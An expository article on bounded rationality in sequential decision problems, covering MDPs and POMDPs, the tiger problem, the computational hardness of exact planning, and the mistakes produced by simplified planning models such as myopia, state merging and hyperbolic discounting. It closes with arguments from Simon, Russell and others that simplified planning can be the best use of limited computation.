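# Planning in simplified models: bounded rationality in agents that make sequences of decisions

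## Sequential decisions and why they are hard to plan exactly

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose when they lack the time, memory or information to work out the best choice. Much of the field concerns single choices, such as a choice between two gambles. In a sequential decision problem, the agent acts many times, and each action changes the situation in which it acts next, so the benefit of a good action may come only later. Examples include a robot crossing an office building and a doctor choosing a course of treatment. To plan, the agent needs a description of how the world will respond to its actions, but the world is nearly always too large to describe in full. The agent therefore plans with a simpler description, and many of its mistakes come from what that description leaves out.

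### Markov decision processes

The standard formal model of a sequential decision is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. The agent may be unsure what its action will do, but it always knows its current state.

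A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the total reward that an agent can expect from following it. If the agent has a fixed number of steps, the total is a plain sum. If the agent continues forever, the total usually discounts rewards at a constant rate, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. The result equals the expected plain sum for an agent whose run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. Such an agent always has the same expected time ahead of it, so, unlike an agent with a deadline, it never has a reason to change its rule.

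The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big]$$

In words, the best an agent can expect with t steps left is its immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best it can expect with t − 1 steps left, when it chooses the action that maximizes this sum. With an infinite horizon, the same function V appears on both sides of the equation.

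A workshop owner has a machine that is either good or worn. Running a good machine earns 10 and leaves it worn half the time. Running a worn machine earns 2 and leaves it worn. Servicing costs 1 and guarantees a good machine on the next step. Two steps remain and there is no discounting. The owner can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. On that step, servicing costs 1 and has no later benefit, so the owner runs the machine in either state, for 10 or for 2. One step earlier, with a worn machine, running earns 2 + 2 = 4, while servicing earns −1 + 10 = 9. With a good machine, running earns 10 plus an even chance of 10 or 2, which averages 16, against 9 for servicing. The best policy is therefore to service a worn machine when two steps remain and run it when one remains. Heavy discounting changes this policy. With a discount factor γ, servicing the worn machine is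 better only if −1 + 10γ exceeds 2 + 2γ, so an owner with γ below 0.375 runs it on both steps.

Working backwards takes far less calculation than comparing every sequence of actions. Over twenty steps the owner has 2^20 possible sequences, more than a million, but the Bellman equation needs only 160 terms (20 steps, 2 states, 2 actions, 2 possible successors), because one calculation covers all the pasts that end in the same state. In general, if the states, actions and steps each number at most K, planning takes on the order of K^4 operations (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*).

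A world described by thirty yes-or-no facts has over a billion states, so planning over all of them can take a lot of computation. In *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, Mundhenk and colleagues (2000) proved that when a problem's description is very compact in this way, computing an optimal policy can take more than polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the description).

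### Hidden states and beliefs

Most agents do not know exactly what state they are in. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent no longer sees s′ itself. What it can keep is a belief, a probability distribution over states, which it revises after every action and observation by Bayes' rule:

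$$b'(s') \propto O(s',a,o) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts where the action has probably taken the agent. The factor in front then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has become a standard test case. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It gains 10 points for opening the reward door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After the agent opens either door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

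If the agent starts with even odds, one growl on the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. Suppose one step remains and the agent gives probability p to the reward being on the right. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), which exceeds the −1 for listening only if p is above 0.9, so one growl, which gives p = 0.85, is not enough to justify opening it.

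With three steps to plan for, the agent first listens twice, for a total reward of −2. If the two growls agree, which happens with probability 0.745, it opens a door for an average reward of about 6.7. If they disagree, it is back at even odds and listens once more. The whole plan is worth about +2.7, whereas opening a door immediately would bring an average of −45 on that step. Listening is valuable only because it allows a better choice later, so an agent can see that value only by planning ahead to what it might hear and what it would then do. This is why gathering information is part of planning in a POMDP. The framework has no separate category of information-gathering actions, and as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, most actions both change the world and reveal something about it.

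The belief sums up everything in the agent's past that bears on its future. A POMDP is therefore an MDP in which the states are beliefs and the reward for an action is averaged over the belief. This average is the true expected reward because the agent computes its belief from a correct model, so the probabilities in it are the true ones. This argument, which depends heavily on the model being correct, is the 1998 paper's answer to the objection that the agent seems to earn reward just for believing that it is somewhere good.

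### Environment, model and search

The environment, the agent's model and the search are easily confused. The environment is the real process that responds to the agent's actions, the model is the description of that process in which the agent plans, and the search is the algorithm that looks for a good policy in the model. Kaelbling and colleagues define planning as finding the best behaviour given "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and the rewards. Under this definition the model matches the environment, so all the difficulty is in the search, whereas a bounded agent plans in a model that differs from its environment.

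In a modified tiger problem, listening is 65% reliable, but the agent's model has it at 85%. One step remains, and the agent has heard two growls on the left. It correctly calculates from its model that the reward is on the right with probability 0.97 and that opening that door has an expected reward of +6.7. The true probability is about 0.78, and the true expected reward is −14.7.

A second agent knows that listening is 65% reliable, but it estimates the value of opening the door by imagining three random outcomes and averaging them. It opens the door only if none of them includes the tiger, which happens about 47% of the time. This agent's model is correct, but its search is limited. Imagining more outcomes would shrink its error towards zero, whereas the first agent would still open the door however long it computed. Their behaviour also differs, since the first agent opens the door every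 time and the second about half the time.

The line between a limited search and a simplified model is not always sharp. An agent that looks five steps ahead can be described as running a truncated search in a full model, or a full search in a model that covers only five steps. The second description is useful because it makes the cut-off a parameter of the model, which an observer can try to estimate. Planning in simplified models is mainly about limits on the model. In practice, specifying an accurate model is also difficult, and *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) identifies this as the practical bottleneck for POMDPs. Its method uses a large language model to propose candidate models and then checks them against data.

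### Why exact planning fails

Even with a perfect model, most agents cannot complete the search for the best plan when the state is hidden. Each step of the tiger problem adds one of three actions and one of two observations to the agent's history, so there are 6 possible histories after one step and about 60 million after ten. The number of complete plans grows even faster. A plan for t steps consists of a first action and, for each observation that might follow, a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. There are therefore 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three, 14,348,907 for four and more than 600 trillion for five.

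Most of these plans are useless, and good algorithms discard them early. Of the 27 two-step plans for the tiger problem, only five are optimal for any belief. With no deadline and some discounting, the agent's optimal policy is simply to listen until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. But Kaelbling and colleagues found no general limit on how complicated the optimal policy can become relative to the size of the problem. Lowering the reliability of listening from 85% to 65% raises the required difference from two growls to five, and the agent needs correspondingly more memory.

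Planning with beliefs instead of histories is still hard, because there are infinitely many beliefs. One can approximate them with a grid. If every probability must be a multiple of one tenth, a problem with two states has 11 grid points, one with ten states has 92,378, and one with twenty has about 20 million. Dobson and colleagues note that a grid fine enough to guarantee a nearly optimal plan can be exponentially large. Researchers call the growth in histories the curse of history and the growth in the grid the curse of dimensionality.

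Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could escape both. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that planning with a hidden state over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Most computer scientists expect these problems to need more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved it. The paper also confirms that MDPs, where the agent sees the state, can be solved in polynomial time.

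Restricting the agent to simple plans does not make planning much easier either. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers policies with short descriptions. Finding the best one is complete for NP^PP, a class that lies inside PSPACE but is still well beyond what anyone knows how to solve efficiently. Even finding the best policy that depends only on the latest observation is NP-hard. Such a policy is trivial to carry out, but the planner still has to evaluate it in the full model, which is one reason to simplify the model itself.

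Planning is even harder without a deadline. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. The analogous question about discounted reward is undecidable too.

That result is easy to overstate. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) separates the cases with and without discounting. With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the best achievable value to any desired accuracy, because distant rewards count for less. It cannot always determine whether the value is exactly at a threshold or slightly above it, but few agents need to know that. The guarantee is mostly theoretical, though, because the approximation can require too much computation. With γ = 0.9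 and rewards between 0 and 1, an error below 0.01 takes 66 steps of lookahead, and a problem with six branches per step, like the tiger problem, has around 10^51 histories of that length. When the aim is to reach some goal eventually and there is no discounting, even approximation is impossible in general, and no algorithm can always come within one third of the best probability of success.

These results describe the worst case, and real problems often have structure that makes planning easier. Fijalkow and colleagues show that the probability of reaching a goal can be approximated after all if the agent never loses track of the state once it knows it. Dobson and colleagues assume only that the latest observation lets the agent guess the state correctly with at least some fixed probability, whatever the state is. Finding a near-optimal plan then takes quasipolynomial time, in which the exponent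 grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This is far better than exponential time, but it may still be too slow for an agent that has to act soon. Under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can do substantially better for all problems that meet this assumption.

### The two questions

Any agent with limited time will thus meet problems that it cannot solve exactly, and will have to plan in a simpler model. Simplifying may be the best use of the computation available. A rough model may even lead to better plans than a detailed one that is slightly wrong. Or simplifying may build in errors that the agent keeps making however much experience it gets. We can't tell from intractability alone which of these is true. In their online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report that people also make systematic errors in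 small POMDPs that a computer solves easily.

The same textbook distinguishes between using a model of an agent to solve a decision problem well and using it to infer what a person wants from what they do. For the second use, a model of perfect planning goes wrong wherever people plan imperfectly. An observer can treat departures from the best action as random noise. But some departures are predictable, as with a student who always means to finish early and always finishes just before the deadline. For these, Evans and colleagues include the bias in the model as a numerical parameter and estimate it together with the person's preferences.

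Behaviour may also not contain enough information to do that, as the two-door example shows. The agent that opened the right-hand door after two growls overrated its hearing, but an agent that knew its hearing was 65% reliable would have opened the same door if it valued meeting the tiger at −35 instead of −100.

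## Ways to simplify a planning model and the mistakes each produces

The agent that overrated its hearing had a wrong model by accident, but other agents have one because they need a model simple enough to plan in. Such an agent can leave things out of its model, merge states, treat chance events as certain or ignore some branches of the search. It can also plan only a few steps ahead, assume that it will soon stop learning, or misjudge its own later choices. Most of these simplifications save a lot of calculation, and each produces a different kind of mistake.

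### Leaving things out

The simplest change is to drop a variable from the state description. Each yes-or-no fact the agent ignores halves the number of states, so keeping ten facts out of thirty cuts the number from about a billion to about a thousand.

An agent can't respond to what its model leaves out. Suppose the workshop owner runs the business indefinitely and wants the highest average income per step. The best policy is to service the machine whenever it is worn. The machine is then good on two thirds of the steps, when the owner earns 10, and is serviced on the rest, when the owner loses 1, so average income is about 6.3 per step. An owner whose model leaves out the machine's condition never services it, because in that model servicing costs 1 and changes nothing. The machine soon wears out and stays worn, and income falls to 2 per step, which the owner can only attribute to chance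 under this model.

Forgetting has much the same effect as deliberately leaving something out of the model. The textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* gives the example of someone who walks around a big city for the first time and forgets where most of the restaurants are. A few days later, they will probably take an inefficient route to one of the restaurants.

### Merging states

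Leaving out a variable merges all the states that differ only in that variable. An agent can also merge only those states whose differences it expects not to matter. The Bellman equation has a term for every combination of state, action and successor, so merging states in groups of ten can cut the calculation by a factor of a hundred.

Suppose another workshop owner never inspects the machine but counts the steps since the last service. This model merges good and worn machines that have run for the same number of steps. The first run after a service earns 10, the second earns 6 on average and the third earns 4. The best fixed schedule is to run the machine twice and then service it, which earns (10 + 6 − 1)/3 = 5 per step, much better than 2 but still short of 6.3. The machine is already worn on half of the second runs, and it is still good at a quarter of the services.

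Merging can also break the Markov property, because what happens next may depend on how the agent reached the merged state. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that remembers only the latest growl merges all the histories that end in the same growl. It is never more than 85% sure where the tiger is, however many growls it hears. That is not enough to justify opening a door, so it keeps listening forever.

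### Treating chance events as certain

An agent can also replace the probabilities in its model with the single most likely outcome. Each action taken in a given state then leads to only one next state, so planning becomes a search for the best path through the model's states. In the tiger problem, having one possible observation per action instead of two would reduce the number of ten-step histories from about 60 million to about 59,000.

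An agent that plans like this takes too many risks when the unlikely outcome is bad. In an example from the textbook, a hiker called Alice wants to reach a peak. The shortest route takes five steps and runs along the top of a steep hill, while a detour takes nine. Reaching the peak adds 10 to her utility, each step subtracts 0.1, and falling down the hill subtracts 10 and ends the hike. On dry ground Alice should take the short route. In wet weather she slips sideways on 10% of her steps, and the textbook's optimal planner takes the detour.

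If half of the slips are downhill, the short route's four steps along the edge give Alice a nearly 19% chance of falling. A fall leaves her 20 worse off than reaching the peak, so the risk lowers her expected utility by about 3.7, while the longer walk lowers it by 0.4. An agent that expects every step to go where it intended considers only the 0.4 and takes the short route in any weather.

Replanning after each surprise helps only if the agent can recover from the surprise. For example, an agent that slips onto a different path can find a new route from there, but not if it falls down a hill it can't climb back up.

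Treating a guess as certain also removes any reason to gather information. An agent that assumes its best guess about the tiger is true never listens, because it expects to learn nothing. It opens a door even when it starts with even odds on where the tiger is.

### Ignoring some branches

A planner prunes when it stops working out what would follow from some of its options. With four possible actions at each step, there are over a million sequences of ten actions. If the planner prunes two of the four at every step, about a thousand remain.

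Pruning an option is harmless if the planner has proved it worse than another. Mistakes arise when the planner discards options on weaker evidence, such as an unpleasant first step.

A small route-finding problem from *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, an article on the mathematics of procrastination, can illustrate how dropping high-cost branches early makes an agent miss the best route. The best route has steps that cost 16, 2 and 2, for a total of 20. The other two routes start with a step that costs 8, followed by either two more steps at 8, for a total of 24, or one at 2 and one at 16, for a total of 26. An agent that drops any branch as soon as it meets a step that costs more than 10 rejects the best route at its first step and takes the one that totals 24.

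This kind of agent avoids early losses even when they lead to larger gains. A workshop owner who drops every plan that includes a loss will never service the machine, and neither will an owner whose model leaves out the machine's condition. If servicing were free, the first owner would service a worn machine, but the second would still see no reason to. The experiments discussed later test whether people prune in this way.

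### Looking only a few steps ahead

A reward-myopic agent plans as if time ran out after a fixed number of steps, C. With t steps left, it chooses the action that would be best if only C steps were left, or t if t is smaller. It takes this action and then plans again in the same way. If C is 5, for example, it plans for steps 1 to 5, then for steps 2 to 6, and so on.

A full planner must work out what to do in every state it might ever reach. A reward-myopic agent considers only the states it could reach within C steps. Looking two steps ahead in the tiger problem means considering only 36 histories.

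The textbook shows the resulting mistake with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives chocolate, which the agent values at c. The other gives either champagne, worth 20, on every trial or nothing on every trial. The agent initially thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the second option gives champagne, and trying it once is enough to find out.

Suppose N trials remain and c is below 20. An agent that always chooses chocolate gets cN. If it tries the unknown option first, there is a 0.3 chance that it finds champagne and gets 20 on all N trials. Otherwise it gets nothing on this trial and goes back to chocolate for the remaining N − 1. The expected total is

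$$0.3 \times 20N + 0.7\,(N-1)\,c = 6N + 0.7\,(N-1)\,c$$

This is greater than cN if

$$c < \frac{6N}{0.3N + 0.7}$$

With ten trials left, the agent should try the unknown option if chocolate is worth less than 16.2. With a hundred trials left, the limit is about 19.5. The limit is this high because the agent gives up only one chocolate if the try fails, but benefits on every later trial if it succeeds.

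A reward-myopic agent uses the same formula with C in place of N whenever more than C trials remain. If it looks one step ahead, it tries the unknown option only if c is below 6, the average that option gives on a single trial. The limit rises to 9.2 for an agent that looks two steps ahead and 11.3 for three steps.

Suppose chocolate is worth 10 and there are ten trials. A full planner tries the unknown option and expects a total of 123. An agent that looks only one or two steps ahead chooses chocolate every time and gets 100. With a hundred trials, the full planner expects 1,293 and the short-sighted agent gets 1,000. The short-sighted agent never corrects its mistake, because choosing chocolate gives it no information about the unknown option.

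Random errors can help a reward-myopic agent because they provide information that the agent would not have gathered on purpose. In one of the textbook's tests, an agent looks one step ahead but sometimes picks the option that seems worse. Over 100 trials with two options of unknown quality, its average reward comes close to what it would get if it knew the better option from the start.

Random errors won't help much when the reward requires a long series of deliberate steps. One example from the textbook is climbing a mountain, which may get more and more exhausting until the climber reaches the summit. A reward-myopic agent that doesn't plan as far ahead as the summit would have no reason to start. A common remedy is to give the agent extra rewards for progress, a method closely related to reward shaping. The designer then has to work out which intermediate steps are worth rewarding, which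 means doing part of the agent's planning for it.

### Expecting to stop learning

An update-myopic agent takes all future rewards into account, but it plans as if it would stop learning from observations after a fixed number of steps. In the textbook's definition, the agent changes the rule by which it expects to revise its beliefs. For a moment d steps into the imagined future, it uses

$$b'(s') \propto I(s',a,o,d) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

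where I is the usual probability of the observation, O(s′, a, o), if d is below the cutoff, and 1 otherwise. After the cutoff, the imagined agent still keeps track of where its own actions take it, but it ignores what it sees. The real agent goes on learning, so its model of its future self is wrong.

This saves calculation because the agent's imagined beliefs stop branching at the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1, the agent considers what it could learn from its next action and what it would then choose in all later trials. This is enough for the chocolate problem because one try of the unknown option reveals everything about it. An update-myopic agent therefore has the correct limit of 16.2 when ten trials remain.

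The chocolate problem is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. According to the textbook, update-myopic agents do well on bandit problems in general and are optimal for some. An agent in a bandit problem can test any option at any time, so it never has to take other actions first to learn about one.

The approach fails when the agent has to travel to reach the information. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent is looking for a restaurant in a foreign city and can judge a restaurant only by looking inside. The agent knows that one nearby restaurant has a quality of 3. Two adjacent restaurants farther away have qualities of 5 and 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Each step the agent walks reduces its utility by 0.01.

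A full planner walks over to the pair, looks inside and eats at the better one, for a reward of nearly 5. If the walk takes six steps, an update-myopic agent with a cutoff of 3 assumes that it will not be able to tell the two restaurants apart when it arrives. It therefore expects an average quality of 2.5 and goes to the restaurant it knows. If the pair were two steps away, the agent would go and look.

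Update-myopia also leads to mistakes when observations are useful only in combination. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem has three steps and can also walk away for a reward of 0. A full planner listens twice, then opens a door if the growls agree and walks away if they don't, which earns about +3 on average. An update-myopic agent with a cutoff of 1 considers only what it could do after a single growl. Opening a door at 85% confidence would earn −6.5 on average, so the agent concludes that listening isn't worth the penalty and walks away immediately.

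### Misjudging one's own later choices

An agent that plans several steps ahead has to predict what it will do at the later steps. Most planners assume they will follow the plan. This assumption is safe for an agent whose preferences stay the same, but some agents' preferences change as rewards get closer.

Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + d when the reward is d days away, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. It prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to it now. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to it now. When the thirtieth day arrives, it reverses its preference and takes the $100. An agent that discounts at a constant rate never reverses its preference like this, because the ratio between the two values stays the same as the days pass.

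Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate the two ways a hyperbolic discounter can plan. Alice, a naive discounter, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. Close to the shop she finds the doughnuts more attractive than the café, and she stops there. Her route was poor whichever place she really preferred, since it didn't get her to the café and another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Beth, a sophisticated discounter, has similar preferences but foresees what she would do near the shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

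Formally, Evans and colleagues define the expected utility of action a in state s, at a delay of d steps from the present, as

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here U is the immediate utility, k sets how steeply the agent discounts, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The naive agent predicts a′ with a delay of d + 1, assuming that it will still discount from today's point of view. The sophisticated agent predicts a′ with a delay of 0. Each agent's delay is 0 when it acts, because that step is then the present, so only the sophisticated agent predicts its own actions correctly.

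Naivety doesn't save much calculation. A naive discounter still plans all the way to the deadline, and it has to plan again each day because its preferences have shifted. A reward-myopic agent also keeps revising its plans, but they are short, which makes them much faster to compute.

#### Putting off work

The textbook's procrastination problem shows how a naive discounter behaves when the work comes before the reward. Doing the work has a utility of −1 and brings a reward of 4 one day later. Each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that doesn't discount works on the first day, for a net gain of 3.

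A naive discounter with k = 2 values working today at −1 + 4/3, or 0.33. It values working tomorrow at −1/3 + 3.9/5, or 0.45, because tomorrow's effort counts for only a third as much. It therefore waits, intending to work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with slightly lower values and waits again.

If the agent has nine days on which it can work, it waits for eight and works on the last, when the reward has fallen to 3.2 and the net gain is 2.2. A longer deadline reduces the gain further. After more than ten days of waiting, the agent doesn't do the work at all, because on the last day it works only if the reward is above 3.

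A sophisticated discounter reasons backwards from the deadline. On the ninth day it would work, because it would have no other chance. On the sixth, seventh and eighth days it would rather wait for the ninth. But on the fifth day, the ninth is far enough away that working now is slightly better. The table shows the values for all nine days, each calculated from that day's point of view.

| Day | Work today | Wait, as the naive agent sees it | Wait, as the sophisticated agent sees it | Choice of the sophisticated agent |
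|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.45 (works on day 2) | wait |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.26 (works on day 5) | work |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.31 (works on day 5) | wait |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.39 (works on day 5) | wait |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.18 (works on day 9) | work |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.21 (works on day 9) | wait |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.26 (works on day 9) | wait |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.31 (works on day 9) | wait |
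| 9 | 0.07 | – | – | work |

The sophisticated agent waits on the first day and works on the second, for a net gain of 2.9. It works on the second day because it knows that it would otherwise put the job off until the fifth, not because it has more willpower than the naive agent.

The course slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) define procrastination as waiting when a time-consistent person with the same long-run discount rate would act. By this definition, the sophisticated agent procrastinates for one day and the naive agent for eight.

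A naive agent can lose a great deal even if its bias is small. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* retells a story by the economist George Akerlof, who had to send a package and kept putting it off. Each day of delay costs 1, and sending the package costs c. The agent inflates today's costs by a factor b, so sending the package today seems worse than sending it tomorrow whenever (b − 1)c is greater than 1. If sending costs 20 and the agent inflates today's costs by only 10%, (b − 1)c is 2, so each day the agent waits, expecting to send the package the next day. With a deadline of 100 days, it pays 120 in total, although it could have paid 21 on the first day.

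#### When foresight makes things worse

Sophistication is sometimes a disadvantage. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin compare naive and sophisticated people who must do something exactly once. They use a simpler form of discounting, in which the present has full weight and every future moment has the same lower weight, β. Sophisticated people are always better off when the cost is immediate, as with writing a paper, but they can be worse off when the reward is immediate, as with seeing a film, because they act too soon.

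Suppose somebody owns a bottle of wine that would give a pleasure of 4 this year, 7 next year, 12 the year after and 20 in the fourth year. With no discounting, the owner would wait for the fourth year. Now suppose β is one half, so the owner counts any future pleasure at half its value. In the third year, drinking the wine is worth 12 and waiting is worth 10, so any such owner who still had the bottle would drink it then. A naive owner doesn't foresee this. This owner compares 4 in the first year and 7 in the second with half of 20, waits both times, and ends up drinking the wine in the third year.

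The sophisticated owner knows that the wine will not last beyond the third year. In the second year, waiting would therefore be worth only half of 12, which is less than 7, so the owner would drink the wine then. In the first year, waiting is worth only half of 7, which is less than 4, so the owner drinks it at once and gets the worst result of all, despite having an accurate model. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a very small present bias can severely harm sophisticated people in this way when rewards are immediate, but can severely harm only naive people when costs are immediate.

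Most people are probably in between. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that people pay for ways to restrict their future choices, which makes sense only if they expect to be tempted. But people also repeatedly and wrongly predict that they will have the willpower to stop smoking tomorrow.

#### Fewer options

Removing options can help an agent that misjudges itself. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* considers a student who must finish two projects in a three-week course. The student's effort is 1 in a week with no projects, 4 in a week with one and 9 in a week with both. Finishing the course is worth 16. The student is naive and gives half weight to everything after the current step, and also to the final reward.

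In the first week the student does nothing and plans to do one project in each of the other two weeks. In the second week, doing one now and one later feels like a cost of 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both to the last week feels like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so the student does nothing again. In the last week, doing both costs 9 but the reward feels worth only 8, so the student drops out. If the teacher requires the first project by the end of the second week, the student completes the course. A time-consistent student could never benefit from losing an option like this.

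#### Other errors about oneself

An agent can misjudge its later choices even without discounting. The textbook gives the example of Q-learning, a widely used algorithm that learns from experience how much total reward each action leads to. It estimates this reward as if the agent will always take the best action from then on, but the agent sometimes takes random actions to explore. The agent therefore underestimates the danger of walking along a cliff, where one random step could send it over the edge. SARSA, a related algorithm, includes the random steps in its estimates.

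### How these mistakes differ from random errors

The usual model of random error is softmax choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αEU), where EU is its expected utility. The agent chooses completely at random if α is 0, and comes closer to always choosing the best action as α grows. A softmax agent can make any mistake, but it is less likely to make mistakes that lose more expected utility.

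A softmax agent is also unlikely to make the same mistake many times in a row. In the procrastination problem, a softmax agent that doesn't discount always rates working today above waiting, so each day it waits with a probability of at most one half. It therefore has at most a 1 in 256 chance of waiting eight times in a row, whereas a naive discounter with k = 2 is certain to do so.

Raising the stakes also affects the two kinds of error differently. If α is 1 and one action is better than another by 1, a softmax agent picks the worse one 27% of the time. If every reward and penalty is ten times larger, it does so only about once in 22,000 choices. The textbook compares this agent to a person who takes inefficient routes when little is at stake but "pulls themself together" when a lot is. The naive discounter still puts off work when the stakes are higher, because it values working today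 at 3.3 and working tomorrow at 4.5. A reward-myopic agent likewise keeps choosing chocolate if all the prizes are ten times better.

Anyone who knows the simplification can predict where the mistake will appear. A naive discounter with k = 1 instead of 2 works on the first day, because it values working today at 1 and working tomorrow at 0.8. An agent that looks two steps ahead tries the unknown option when chocolate is worth 9, but not when it is worth 10.

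## The case that simplified planning is the best use of limited computation

A workshop owner who services a good machine has made a mistake by the standard of perfect planning in a complete model. But no real agent can meet that standard in most problems, so it may be fairer to compare the owner with agents that have the same limits. Many economists, computer scientists and psychologists argue that simplified planning often does well in this comparison, because the computation it saves is worth more than the reward it loses.

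### Good enough choices

The argument goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he pointed out that there was no evidence that people facing complicated choices do the calculations economists attributed to them. He suggested that they simplify their model of the situation until they can handle it. For example, a chooser can sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and take the first satisfactory option they find. Simon later called this satisficing, and the standard an option has to meet is the chooser's aspiration level.

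Suppose somebody is selling a house and gets one offer a week, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000. Each week of waiting costs $2,000. A seller who takes the first offer above $280,000 waits five weeks on average and sells for an average of $290,000, which leaves $280,000 after costs. A seller who collects twenty offers and takes the best one gets about $295,000 but spends $40,000 on waiting. The best number of offers to fix in advance is six, which leaves about $274,000. The first seller, who is satisficing, does better than with either fixed number and only has to compare each offer with a single threshold.

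In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon added that the amount of calculation an organism needs depends on where it lives. He imagined an animal that wanders until it sees food and then heads for it. If the animal has a one in ten chance of seeing food at each step and can go 60 steps without eating, its chance of starving before its next meal is less than 0.2%. A detailed map would save it some walking but hardly affect its survival.

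*Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) points to a 1955 passage in which Simon suggests that the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism". A slow brain or a small memory is then a fact that the chooser has to work around, like the cost of waiting for another offer. It makes sense to ask what the best choice is given that fact, even though people usually associate bounded rationality with the view that we shouldn't explain choices as optimal at all.

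### What a computation is worth

If thinking has a cost, an agent can compare that cost with the benefit. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice, minus the cost of computing:

$$\text{value of computation} = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a_{\text{after}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[U(a_{\text{before}})\big] - \text{cost}$$

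Here a_before is the action the agent would take without the computation, and a_after is the action it would take once it had the result.

For example, a traveller can take a direct train, which takes 30 minutes, or a route with a change, which she thinks is equally likely to take 24 minutes or 40. She could spend 2 minutes working out which from a timetable. If she doesn't, she takes the direct train, because the other route takes 32 minutes on average. If she does, there is an even chance that she finds the other route is faster and saves 6 minutes. Otherwise she takes the direct train anyway. The expected improvement is 3 minutes, so the computation saves her 1 minute on average after subtracting the 2 minutes it takes. If the direct train took 25 minutes, the expected improvement would be only half a minute, so she should take that train without checking the timetable.

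A computation that can't change what the agent does is therefore wasted. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, prove a version of this for bandit problems. Their agent can either act or take a fixed penalty to extend its plan by one more possible action and its outcomes. It assumes that beyond the end of its plan it will stop learning and stick with whichever option looks best, much like the update-myopic agent. They show that the best such agent thinks only when doing so will change its next action. It can leave calculations about later situations until those situations arise, and most of those situations never will.

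In the chocolate problem, with ten trials and chocolate worth 10, a short-sighted agent chooses chocolate every time and gets a total of 100. Working out what it could learn from the unknown option raises its expected total to 123. Skipping that calculation is therefore a mistake if the time and computation it takes are worth less than 23, and sensible if they are worth more.

### The best program for a given machine

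An agent faces many decisions in its life, and its program determines both what it does and how long it thinks about each one. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore ask which program is best instead of which action is best. They call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs that it can run, **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in them. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so V already takes account of the harm done by thinking too slowly.

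Chess shows how the best use of limited computation differs from perfect rationality. A program could in principle find the perfect move by searching to the end of the game, but the search might take 10^50 times too long, and the program would lose on time. No program plays perfectly under tournament rules on an ordinary computer. But only finitely many programs fit in the computer's memory, so at least one of them must have the best expected results, though nobody knows which.

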